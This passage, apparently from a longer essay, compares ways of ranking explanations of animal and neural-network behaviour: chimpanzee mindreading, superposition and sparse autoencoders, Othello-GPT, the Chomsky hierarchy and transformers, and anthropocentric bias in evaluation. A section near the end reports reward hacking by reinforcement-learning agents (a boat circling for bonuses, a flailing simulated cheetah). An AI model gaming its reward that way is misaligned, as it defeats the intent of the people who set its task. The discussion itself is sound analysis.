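The primatologist Andrew Whiten applied the idea to mindreading, or attributing mental states to others. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one and tends to take the piece that its rival cannot see. The subordinate may represent what its rival sees, or it may have learned rules about behaviour, such as leaving alone any food that a dominant animal has faced. *Snipping or Editing?*, a commentary on this dispute, explains that advocates of mindreading call their hypothesis the parsimonious one because it unifies several behaviours that would otherwise each need a rule.

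Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn object that a chimpanzee cannot observe what its rival sees and has to infer it from cues such as where the rival's face points. The mindreading hypothesis therefore requires the chimpanzee to represent those cues as well as the mental state, and the cues alone could explain its behaviour. They conclude that experiments of the current kind cannot provide evidence of mindreading even in principle, as Halina (2015) recounts in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*.

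The objection is sound for a single response, where the inner state only adds a link. When a model covers several responses, an inner state can reduce the number of links. In the story of Ann's keys, Ann might learn that Ben moved them by watching him, getting a phone call or finding a note. Predicting only where she will look takes three direct links, or four links if the model includes a state for her belief. If the model also predicts what she will tell a friend and whether the empty drawer will surprise her, it needs nine direct links, or six links through the belief.

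However, this saving does not show that the inner state stands for a belief. Andrews (2005) notes ample evidence that chimpanzees sort things into categories and use these to decide how to respond. In her view, the issue is whether any of the categories are psychological. A state that means "the rival was facing the food" saves as many links as one that means "the rival saw the food". Similarly, "someone has informed Ann" would save as many as "Ann believes" in the examples above. First-order and second-order states also count equally.

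Sober answered the objection by scoring the two hypotheses with model-selection formulas like AIC. Clatterbuck rejects that answer, and in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) she applies the formulas to the chimpanzee's own model of how others behave. If a mindreading model has fewer adjustable parameters than a long list of behaviour rules, then by AIC's reasoning a chimpanzee that has it should predict its rivals better in unfamiliar situations. Mindreading would then bring an adaptive advantage, so the extra state would not be idle. Halina argues instead that data that merely fit a hypothesis are weak evidence for it, and that good evidence comes from a test the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. The experiments test mindreading in this way, but they do not test the behaviour rules that critics propose as alternatives.

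### Why features are hard to count

Researchers cannot count a chimpanzee's representations by looking inside its brain, but they might hope to do so with a neural network. Counting each neuron (an individual unit of the network) as one representation fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can hold more features than it has dimensions (the numbers in each internal list) if it lets the directions of the features overlap, which they call superposition. Their toy network squeezes a list x of feature strengths into a shorter list h, then tries to restore it as y:

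h = Wx

y = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>h + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Three features can fit in two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart. With b at zero, if only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the network computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns this into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both come out at half strength. This works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

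Overlap is unavoidable once a network represents more features than it has dimensions. With fewer features, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes, all the directions can be at right angles. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures crowding as the sum of the squares of all the entries in W, divided by the number of dimensions. For the three directions above, each of length 1, this gives 1.5 features per dimension. But the calculation requires W, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Elhage and colleagues thought real networks probably use superposition too, but they were much less certain that the geometry of the toy networks would carry over.

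Researchers therefore try to recover the features with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries came up earlier as a way to describe a network in fewer bits. For a list x of the network's internal numbers, the autoencoder computes

f = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b<sub>dec</sub>

σ sets negative or weak values to zero, so f gives the active dictionary entries and their strengths. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one entry, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number or strength of active entries. The TopK type has no penalty and instead keeps only the k strongest entries for each token. In every version, the researcher chooses the number of columns in W<sub>dec</sub> before training starts, so the method does not discover the size of the dictionary.

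Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for a size at which the dictionary would be complete and its entries indivisible. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2's small version, each twice as large as the last and all with the same penalty on active entries. Four of the eight show the trend:

| Entries in the dictionary | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
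|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error fell with each doubling of the dictionary, but by less each time. The number of active entries hardly changed after the first few doublings. An explanation that uses the largest autoencoder would posit 128 times as many representations as one that uses the smallest if every dictionary entry counts, but only about a quarter more if just the active entries count.

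Some entries in the larger dictionaries were new. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Others combined old ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each of three colours and three shapes, so a blue square activates two entries. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training penalises active entries, so it favours the combinations. To find such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the 49,152-entry dictionary. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words that begin with E. This second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and the experiments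 covered two fairly small models. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether a network has one correct set of units, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting parameters. They matched up the features in each pair and counted two as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features on a small Pythia model, with about 32,000 features each, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of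 them appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had a clear interpretation, so they were not simply noise.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute such results to smaller dictionaries and to the older type of autoencoder, which uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty. They also found this type more stable than TopK autoencoders. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the network really uses.

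The best reply so far comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. About 52 per cent of the features turned up in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent, the unstable ones, turned up in at most 5 per cent. Ten times more training still left about 8 per cent unstable. But removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

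Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same region of the network's activity, even though their individual directions differ. In the same way, two people could draw different pairs of axes on a sheet of paper and locate every point on it equally well. To test this idea, the researchers built artificial data from 80 features with independent directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from run to run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that features sharing a plane can produce instability, but not that they account for every unstable feature in a real model.

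A researcher could count dimensions instead of features, since the region is reproducible, but then a plane that holds 20 features would count the same as a plane that holds two. A researcher could also count only stable features, but how many there are depends on the dictionary, the type of autoencoder and the chosen similarity threshold. Checking a feature's stability before counting it is still worthwhile. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained parameters, few features were stable, but automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of them.

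### Othello-GPT: one board or many rules

Researchers can compare two explanations of one behaviour by testing whether the network has the states each one posits and whether it uses them, without counting all its features. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts Othello moves, is probably the most closely studied case.

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, such as "C4", and never the board or the rules. After training, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before.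 To check whether it had memorized the games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate on games it had not seen was still 0.02 per cent.

One explanation is that the network keeps track of the board and works out the legal moves from it. Another is that it uses many local rules to predict the next move directly from past moves. Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board using probes, small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activations. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong, hardly better than on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong.

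Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had been trained on the wrong labels. The Othello network plays both sides in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6 per cent accurate. So the form of a representation, and how complicated it seems, can depend on the researcher's vocabulary. Later, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) described a linear probe that succeeds even on a one-layer network, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025) concluded that seven language models learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello.

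A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the decisive experiments edited the network's internal state. Li and colleagues adjusted the internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. For boards that no legal game could produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction to the internal numbers in each layer. Changing one inner state changed several responses together, as it should with thirst in Miller's account. A set of separate rules from past moves to next moves gives no reason to expect this.

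The board representation does not explain all of the network's predictions, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represented the whole board correctly. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler cue may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that the network has more than one way to predict moves.

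There is also good evidence for local rules, but these rules use the state of the board. A corner square, for example, can be legal in 18 ways, because the line of trapped discs can run in three directions and contain from one to six discs. The 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns in total. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activity from the state of the board with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In the sixth of the eight layers, short trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Many of these neurons respond to specific patterns that make a particular move legal. Other local rules update the record of the board. One neuron responds when a player has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent.

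The three possible accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | What it posits | If researchers edit one disc | If they switch off the neurons for one pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules without a board | Links from past moves to next moves | No orderly change | Only moves that rely on those links suffer |
| Board and one general method | 64 squares and one procedure | Every move that depends on the disc changes | All patterns suffer about equally |
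| Board and local rules | 64 squares and up to 960 patterns | Every move that depends on the disc changes | Mainly that pattern suffers |

Singh and colleagues carried out the experiment in the last column. For each square, they switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured how often the probability of the legal move fell below a tenth of its original value. Excluding the 12 squares around the centre, where the results were poorer, this happened in 34 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal and 8 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. The difference favours the board with local rules, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Other researchers have also found circuits for flipping discs that do not follow local rules.

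Ranking the three accounts by how many representations they posit requires first deciding what counts as one representation. The board is one representation if it counts as a whole, 64 if each square counts, and 192 if each square's "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions count separately. The local rules have the same ambiguity. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* defines a family of flipping rules by a square, a direction and a number of discs. One sentence can state the family, but the network may need a separate neuron for each rule. A transformer has no loop for applying one procedure to each square in turn, so even a general method might exist inside it as many copies. If it does, "one general method" and "many local rules" could describe the same mechanism, depending on whether one counts the method or its copies.

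On either way of counting the board, the account with one general method posits less than the account with local rules, so it is the lower of the two. But the experiment with switched-off neurons is evidence against it, at least if the method is supposed to exist only once. A further test would be to train a network on games in which one pattern, say a diagonal of three discs ending in a particular corner, never makes a move legal, and then see whether the network handles that pattern. It should if it uses a general method, but not if it uses separate rules. The games that Li and colleagues left out cannot serve as this test, because the remaining openings lead to the same local patterns.

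## Ranking by computational power

The number of representations in a process depends on what we treat as a single representation. Ranking by computational power avoids that problem by comparing the kinds of memory that processes need. An explanation is higher if the process it describes requires a more capable machine. The standard ranking of machines is the Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky developed in the 1950s while looking for a formal account of human language.

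### Four kinds of memory

In this theory a language is any set of strings of symbols, whether or not they mean anything. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. All the machines in the hierarchy have a controller with a fixed number of internal states, and they differ in what further memory they have. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, give an example language for each level:

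| Level | Machine | Memory besides its states | Example language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state automaton | None | Any number of 0s followed by any number of 1s |
| Context-free | Push-down automaton | A stack, with only the top item within reach | Palindromes, such as 0110 |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | A tape of limited length, with every entry within reach | Any word written twice, such as 011011 |
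| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually stop |

A simpler context-free language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A finite-state automaton cannot recognise it. Suppose, for example, that the automaton has ten states. There are eleven possible counts of a's from zero to ten, so two of them, say three and seven, must leave it in the same state. Its behaviour from that point is the same for both, so if it accepts three a's followed by three b's, it also accepts seven a's followed by three b's. A machine with a stack can recognise the language by adding a mark for each a, removing one for each b, and checking that none is left.

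Each level includes everything below it, because each machine contains the simpler ones. Morgan had to assume that whatever has a higher faculty also has the lower one, and he relied on ancestry to support this. For classes of machines, it follows from the definitions. Individual systems can still fail at tasks on a lower level, so a person who can handle nested sentences cannot handle every regular language. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, point out that the Manhattan phone book is regular because it is a finite list, yet no human could memorise it.

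### Two scales for animal minds

The biologist Tecumseh Fitch has proposed this boundary as a difference between humans and most other species. In *Toward a computational framework for cognitive biology* (2014), he argues that people readily infer tree structures from sequences, a tendency he calls dendrophilia. In "the dog that the cat scratched barked", one clause sits inside another, and a listener has to remember "the dog" until its verb arrives. Fitch thinks this takes some neural equivalent of a stack. He hopes that such claims will replace the opposition between associative and cognitive explanations, which he considers too ill-defined to test.

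Fitch and Marc Hauser had earlier played syllables to students and to cotton-top tamarin monkeys. In one pattern, a woman's voice alternated with a man's. In the other, a run of syllables in the woman's voice came before an equally long run in the man's. The students learned both patterns, but the monkeys noticed violations only of the alternating one, which is regular. Starlings later learned the pattern of equal runs after training. But a bird could pass many such tests by accepting any run of one sound followed by any run of the other, which is a regular rule, so experimenters also have to test unequal runs and runs longer than those in training. The starlings passed these tests too, but other researchers replied that each bird might be following a different regular rule, and that pooling the birds' results made them look more capable than any one of them was. Fitch and Friederici considered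 the question open.

Later evidence has made a sharp boundary between humans and other animals less likely. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, carrion crows arranged brackets in nested order, as in "([])", in about 40 per cent of their responses, similar to children aged three to four. Macaques did so only after extra training. *Dendrophilia versus continuity in hierarchical reasoning*, which compares adults, children, crows and monkeys, concludes that the capacity is not exclusive to humans.

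Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, propose a different scale, based on how information moves through a nervous system. They distinguish five computational architectures. A hydra has a net of nerves with no centre. A flatworm has a brain that mostly passes signals one way, from senses to muscles. An insect's brain feeds results back into earlier stages, which keeps information active over time. Vertebrates run many such loops in parallel, and the human brain can also represent its own flow of control and change it. Barron and colleagues call these steps "cumulative but not progressive", since each builds on the one before but none is better for every animal. They count a change as a major transition if it alters what can evolve afterwards.

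They allow that the idea of an architecture could apply to systems other than animals, and *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* already applies it to lab-grown brain tissue. A transformer would be hard to place. Within one pass, information flows only forwards, as it mostly does in the flatworm, but many attention heads work in parallel, and a model that reads its own output has a feedback loop. Placing it would not help much in ranking rival explanations of one model's behaviour, because the architecture, like the parameter count, belongs to the whole model and is the same whichever explanation is right.

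### What transformers find easy

Delétang and colleagues tested whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts what neural networks can learn. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. A network that has learned the right method should cope with the longer strings, whereas one that has learned regularities peculiar to short strings should not. The comparison included recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry an internal state forward, and versions of these with an added stack or tape. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, for the best of ten training runs:

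| Task | Level | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of 1s odd or even? | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Sort the symbols | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the first three tasks and 20 per cent on sorting. Recurrent networks roughly followed the hierarchy, moving up a level with each addition to their memory. The transformer did not follow it, scoring close to chance on parity, which needs only two states, but doing well on a sorting task two levels higher. Sorting a string only requires counting each symbol, so it is easy for any system that can count.

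Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers fail on longer strings because the numbers encoding each token's position take unfamiliar values there. That seems unlikely to explain the failure on parity, which does not depend on order, especially as one of their five variants had no such numbers. A likelier reason is that attention takes weighted averages. A network can get the proportion of 1s from an average, and it can tell whether a string of any length has more 1s than 0s by checking whether that proportion is above one half. But the parity answer flips every time the number of 1s rises by one. There are 40 flips over the possible counts in a string of 40 symbols and 500 in a string of 500, so a rule fitted to short strings fails on long ones.

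Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments could not rule out that some setting of the parameters would work. Theorists have studied that question separately, and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gathers their proofs. Many of these compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. The comparison suits transformers because they have a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The most important class, TC<sup>0</sup>, contains the languages that circuits of fixed depth can recognise if their size grows no faster than some power of the input length and they may include gates that check whether at least half of their inputs are 1. With realistic numerical precision, a transformer that answers straight away falls within TC<sup>0</sup>. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that this still holds for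 essentially all known results.

TC<sup>0</sup> contains some languages above the context-free level of the Chomsky hierarchy but probably excludes some regular ones. One language above the context-free level consists of strings of several kinds of bracket in which each kind must balance but the kinds may cross, as in "([)]". A transformer can recognise it by keeping a separate tally for each kind. Deciding whether a list of moves returns five cups in a row to their original order is a regular problem, because a finite-state automaton can do it with 120 states, one per arrangement. But the problem is outside TC<sup>0</sup> if, as most theorists believe, TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than the next class up. Parity is inside TC<sup>0</sup>, and researchers have constructed a transformer that recognises it, but training does not find such a solution, even for strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

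More recent work has tried to describe what transformers learn rather than what they could express. Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that, under an idealised model of learning, transformers trained on short strings will generalise to longer ones for any language definable in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Experiments suggest that they usually fail to do so for other languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) characterises exactly which regular languages C-RASP can define, and gives a procedure for deciding whether it can define a given one. One example compares strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" with strings built from "ab" and "aabb". The automata for the two languages look similar, but transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled longer strings, of up to 150, much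 better for one language than for the other.

If a light has an "on" button and an "off" button, whether it is lit depends only on which was pressed last, so two states are enough to track it. C-RASP also cannot express this when any number of irrelevant events may follow the last press. Tracking a light with a single button that switches it on and off in turn is the parity problem. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) confirms the contrast with counting. Accuracy on a set of longer strings never fell below 96.8 per cent in its majority tasks, while performance on versions of parity did not extend to longer strings.

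One could replace Chomsky's levels with membership of C-RASP and call an explanation lower if it posits only what transformers readily learn. That would predict transformers' behaviour better, but the scale would apply to only one network design and would reverse some familiar verdicts. For example, comparing two totals would rank lower than remembering which of two buttons was pressed last, even though remembering this takes only one bit.

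### Finite networks and written steps

Strictly speaking, every real network belongs on the lowest level. If strings have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a finite-state automaton with enough states can recognise any finite set. The same is true of brains. Strobl and colleagues defend the assumption of unlimited length by noting that practical limits on length keep growing and that the predicted failures on parity already appear in short strings.

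The assumption also makes descriptions shorter. A finite-state automaton needs about 2,000 states to check that a run of up to 1,000 a's is followed by the same number of b's, while a program with a counter can do it in a few lines. Fitch and Friederici recount a similar argument about English by the psychologist Willem Levelt. A verb may have to agree with a noun 15 words earlier, and a finite-state model that predicted each word from the preceding ones would need more than a billion parameters to capture this. Both arguments concern the length of a description, not its computational power. De Santo and Rawski (2020), in *What can formal language theory do for animal cognition studies?*, insist on separating the two. They criticise an analysis of gibbon song that used a context-free grammar and cited its compactness as an advantage. Any regular pattern also has a context-free description,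 so finding one proves nothing about the animal's memory.

A model's level also changes if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For parity, a model could write "odd" or "even" after each symbol. Each new word then depends only on the last word written and the next symbol, because the last word records the automaton's state. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the gain depends on the number of steps. If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If they grow in proportion to its length, the model can recognise every regular language, including the problem of the five cups, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive level. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

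These results concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), a transformer with a fixed set of tokens remains within TC<sup>0</sup>, even with a chain of thought, if what it learns on short inputs must be guaranteed to extend to long ones. The same network can therefore rank at different levels depending on whether it may write before answering, and on whether the ranking considers what it could compute with ideal parameters or what it can learn to compute. An explanation of the network's behaviour has to specify both conditions before anyone can rank that explanation by power.

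### Rivals on the same level

Most rival psychological explanations do not differ in computational class. When the dog Tony lifted the latch, a habit would have needed only a link from one sight to one movement, and a plan that looked ahead through the gate's few possible conditions would also have needed only a fixed number of states. With two hiding places, a record of where Ann's keys are, where Ann thinks they are and where Ben thinks they are has eight possible settings, so the belief-tracking account is regular, as is the word-association account. The two would differ in level only if the stories could nest beliefs without limit, as in "Ann thinks that Ben thinks that Ann thinks". Computational class also does not separate rival explanations of modular addition, because there are finitely many sums.

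Two processes at the same level of the hierarchy can also use different methods. Fitch and Friederici describe three ways to recognise equal runs of a's and b's. One can count both runs and compare, match each b with the most recent unmatched a, or match the first a with the first b, the second with the second, and so on. All three require more than a finite-state automaton. In one experiment, Dutch volunteers rejected unequal runs, so they had gone beyond the regular rules. But they did not notice when particular a's and b's were wrongly paired, which suggested that they were counting, something the hierarchy alone could not have shown.

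### When power settles a dispute

Ranking by computational power is most useful when one of the rival explanations lacks the memory to produce the behaviour. Suppose a model that completes computer code always supplies the right closing bracket. One explanation is that it keeps a separate tally for each kind of bracket, and another is that it keeps track of their order. After "([", both "]" and ")" are consistent with the tallies, but only "]" is consistent with the order. Since the model always chooses "]", tallies alone cannot explain its behaviour, and it no longer matters which explanation was lower.

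A sceptic could still say that the model has stored the common arrangements of brackets. With three kinds of bracket and at most ten open at once, there are 88,573 possible sequences of open brackets, and a finite-state account needs a state for each. A researcher could test the model on rare combinations and on deeper nesting than the training text contains. Success would count heavily against a stored list, while a sharp drop in accuracy just beyond the training depth would count in favour of one. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* argues that a system may have hierarchical structure without being able to extend it indefinitely, so an eventual failure would not by itself show that the model ignored nesting.

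Limits on depth can rule out explanations as well. A transformer with 40 layers cannot apply 1,000 moves to the five cups one after another in a single pass, because each layer adds only one round of exchange between tokens. An explanation in which it follows the cups move by move, without writing anything down, must therefore be wrong. The model might still get the right answer by combining neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs of pairs, which would take ten rounds, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Yang, Veseli and colleagues note that depth that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough for every regular language, so a fixed number of layers may in theory be enough for inputs far longer than any user would type.

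Where both accounts could produce the behaviour, researchers have to look inside the network. Delétang and colleagues did this with the recurrent networks that had a stack. On parity, these networks never put anything on the stack, so they were working as finite-state automata even though the stack would have let them do more. On reversing a string, they put each symbol on the stack and then took the symbols off in turn. A transformer has no separate stack to watch, so anyone who claims that it uses one has to find the equivalent in its internal states and show, by altering those states, that the output depends on it.

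## Measuring distance from human cognition

By another yardstick, one explanation is lower than another if the process it describes is less like human thinking. Many observers have this comparison in mind when they call an explanation of a machine's behaviour "lower", though none of the yardsticks so far refers to people. For example, a language model might answer the question about Ann's keys by keeping track of what she believes, which is roughly what a person would do. That sounds like a grander explanation than finding the right word by its position in the text, which no ordinary reader does.

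Morgan's view that we can gauge other minds only by our own does not support ranking processes by their distance from human cognition, because it concerns how we learn about other minds, not what makes a process low. Humans have both the lower and the higher faculties he described. A person who reaches for the light switch on entering a dark room acts from habit, much as Tony did at the gate. A process can also be both sophisticated and unlike ours, as it would be if a bat built a mental map of its surroundings from echoes.

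### Misjudging the distance

Anthropomorphism, the error that Morgan's canon guards against, makes other minds seem closer to ours than the evidence warrants. De Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the opposite error, refusing in advance to see human-like traits in non-humans. He was thinking mainly of our close relatives. A language model isn't related to us, but it learned from text that people wrote, which is also a reason to expect some resemblance.

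The comparison can also go wrong by exaggerating human ability. Cameron Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013) introduced the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other species against such an exaggerated picture. Its main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see. To represent another's state of mind, an animal needs an internal state that reliably accompanies it, but nobody has specified how reliably, or in how many situations. Buckner objects that sceptics such as Povinelli set the requirement at the highest level of human performance, although Povinelli has conceded that people do without this ability in most everyday interactions. Buckner adds that Morgan's canon does not protect against this bias.

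It is easy to make the same mistake with the keys. Someone who denies that a model tracks beliefs because it gets one story in twenty wrong should check how many stories people get wrong. Buckner is also wary of words like "real" and "genuine". Some critics of neural networks have argued that a system has really learned something only if it can demonstrate it from formal definitions, but by that standard children do not really learn to walk or talk.

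### Two charges against neural networks

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, examines four common reasons for thinking that deep (many-layered) neural networks work quite differently from human minds. One is that the networks need far more data. Engineers commonly use ImageNet, a collection of 14 million hand-labelled images, to train networks that label pictures. AlphaGo learned from over 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million against itself, whereas its opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. People also seem able to learn a new handwritten character from a single example.

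Buckner answers that the critics undercount human examples. We would ordinarily count a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, but each new angle on the toy may give the brain something more to learn from. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and recordings from sleeping rats suggest that it makes up new ones, such as routes through a maze that the rat never took. Buckner puts the total at tens of thousands of examples. Similarly, an adult who learns a new handwritten character at a glance has had years of practice with other characters.

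A critic can accept all this and still object that seeing one toy 7,000 times is not the same as seeing 7,000 toys. Replay also cannot easily close the gap in Go, since Lee would have had to go over every game of his life 2,000 times, and an old game teaches less than a new one. Buckner admits that it is hard to decide which features of human learning to count. He concludes that the charge is unfair until someone knows how much experience an adult's quick learning depends on. This leaves the distance unknown and does not show that it is small. He also leaves out language. The difference is probably greatest there, because a large language model trains on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

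Another charge is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to encourage. Reinforcement learning trains a network by scoring its behaviour. OpenAI researchers used it to train a network to play a boat-racing game, and the network learned to steer in tight circles off the course, collecting bonus items that kept reappearing, and never finished the race. Another network, rewarded for moving a simulated cheetah forward, made it fall over and flop along on its back by flailing its legs. Critics take such cases to show that the networks don't understand the tasks.

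Buckner compares the boat with people who play badly balanced video games. In *Fallout 4*, players discovered that building a copper statue earned a few experience points, and some spent twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of them. The designers correct the rewards in such cases, and nobody concludes that the players have misunderstood the game. Outside games, people chase credit scores, citation counts and social media likes at the expense of what those numbers were meant to measure.

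The critic's best reply is that similar behaviour can have different causes. The statue builder knows what the game is about, could explain the trick to a friend, and would stop if someone offered a prize for finishing the story. The boat network learned only from its score and would have needed retraining to finish the race. Buckner's comparison still shows that the behaviour alone is not evidence of an alien process. If "it only chases the score" is a low explanation of the boat, it is an equally low explanation of the statue builder. Buckner does not claim to have established a deep similarity between networks and minds.

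### Excusable failures and unfamiliar methods

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two errors that make language models look less capable than they are. It distinguishes performance, how closely a system meets some standard in a test, from competence, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Researchers often ask whether a model passed a test without having the competence, but much less often whether it failed despite having it. Neglecting the second question is one of the two errors, which the paper calls auxiliary oversight.

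Such failures have several causes. A test may demand something besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, models do better when researchers compare the probabilities they give to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers ask them which sentence is better English. People and models may also be tested under different conditions. In one study, people outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, models did at least as well as people. A model may also have too little computation available, as when it has to answer without writing out its steps. Finally, one of its circuits may interfere with another, as memorized answers did for a time in the modular-addition networks that Nanda and colleagues studied.

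A striking case came in September 2026, when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all the games. A language model needs a harness to play them. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define this as the code around a model that controls how it is called, which includes writing its prompts and keeping track of where things stand. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one harness and 99.9 per cent on another. The organisation, which runs the test, used both harnesses at six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of the six were:

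| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

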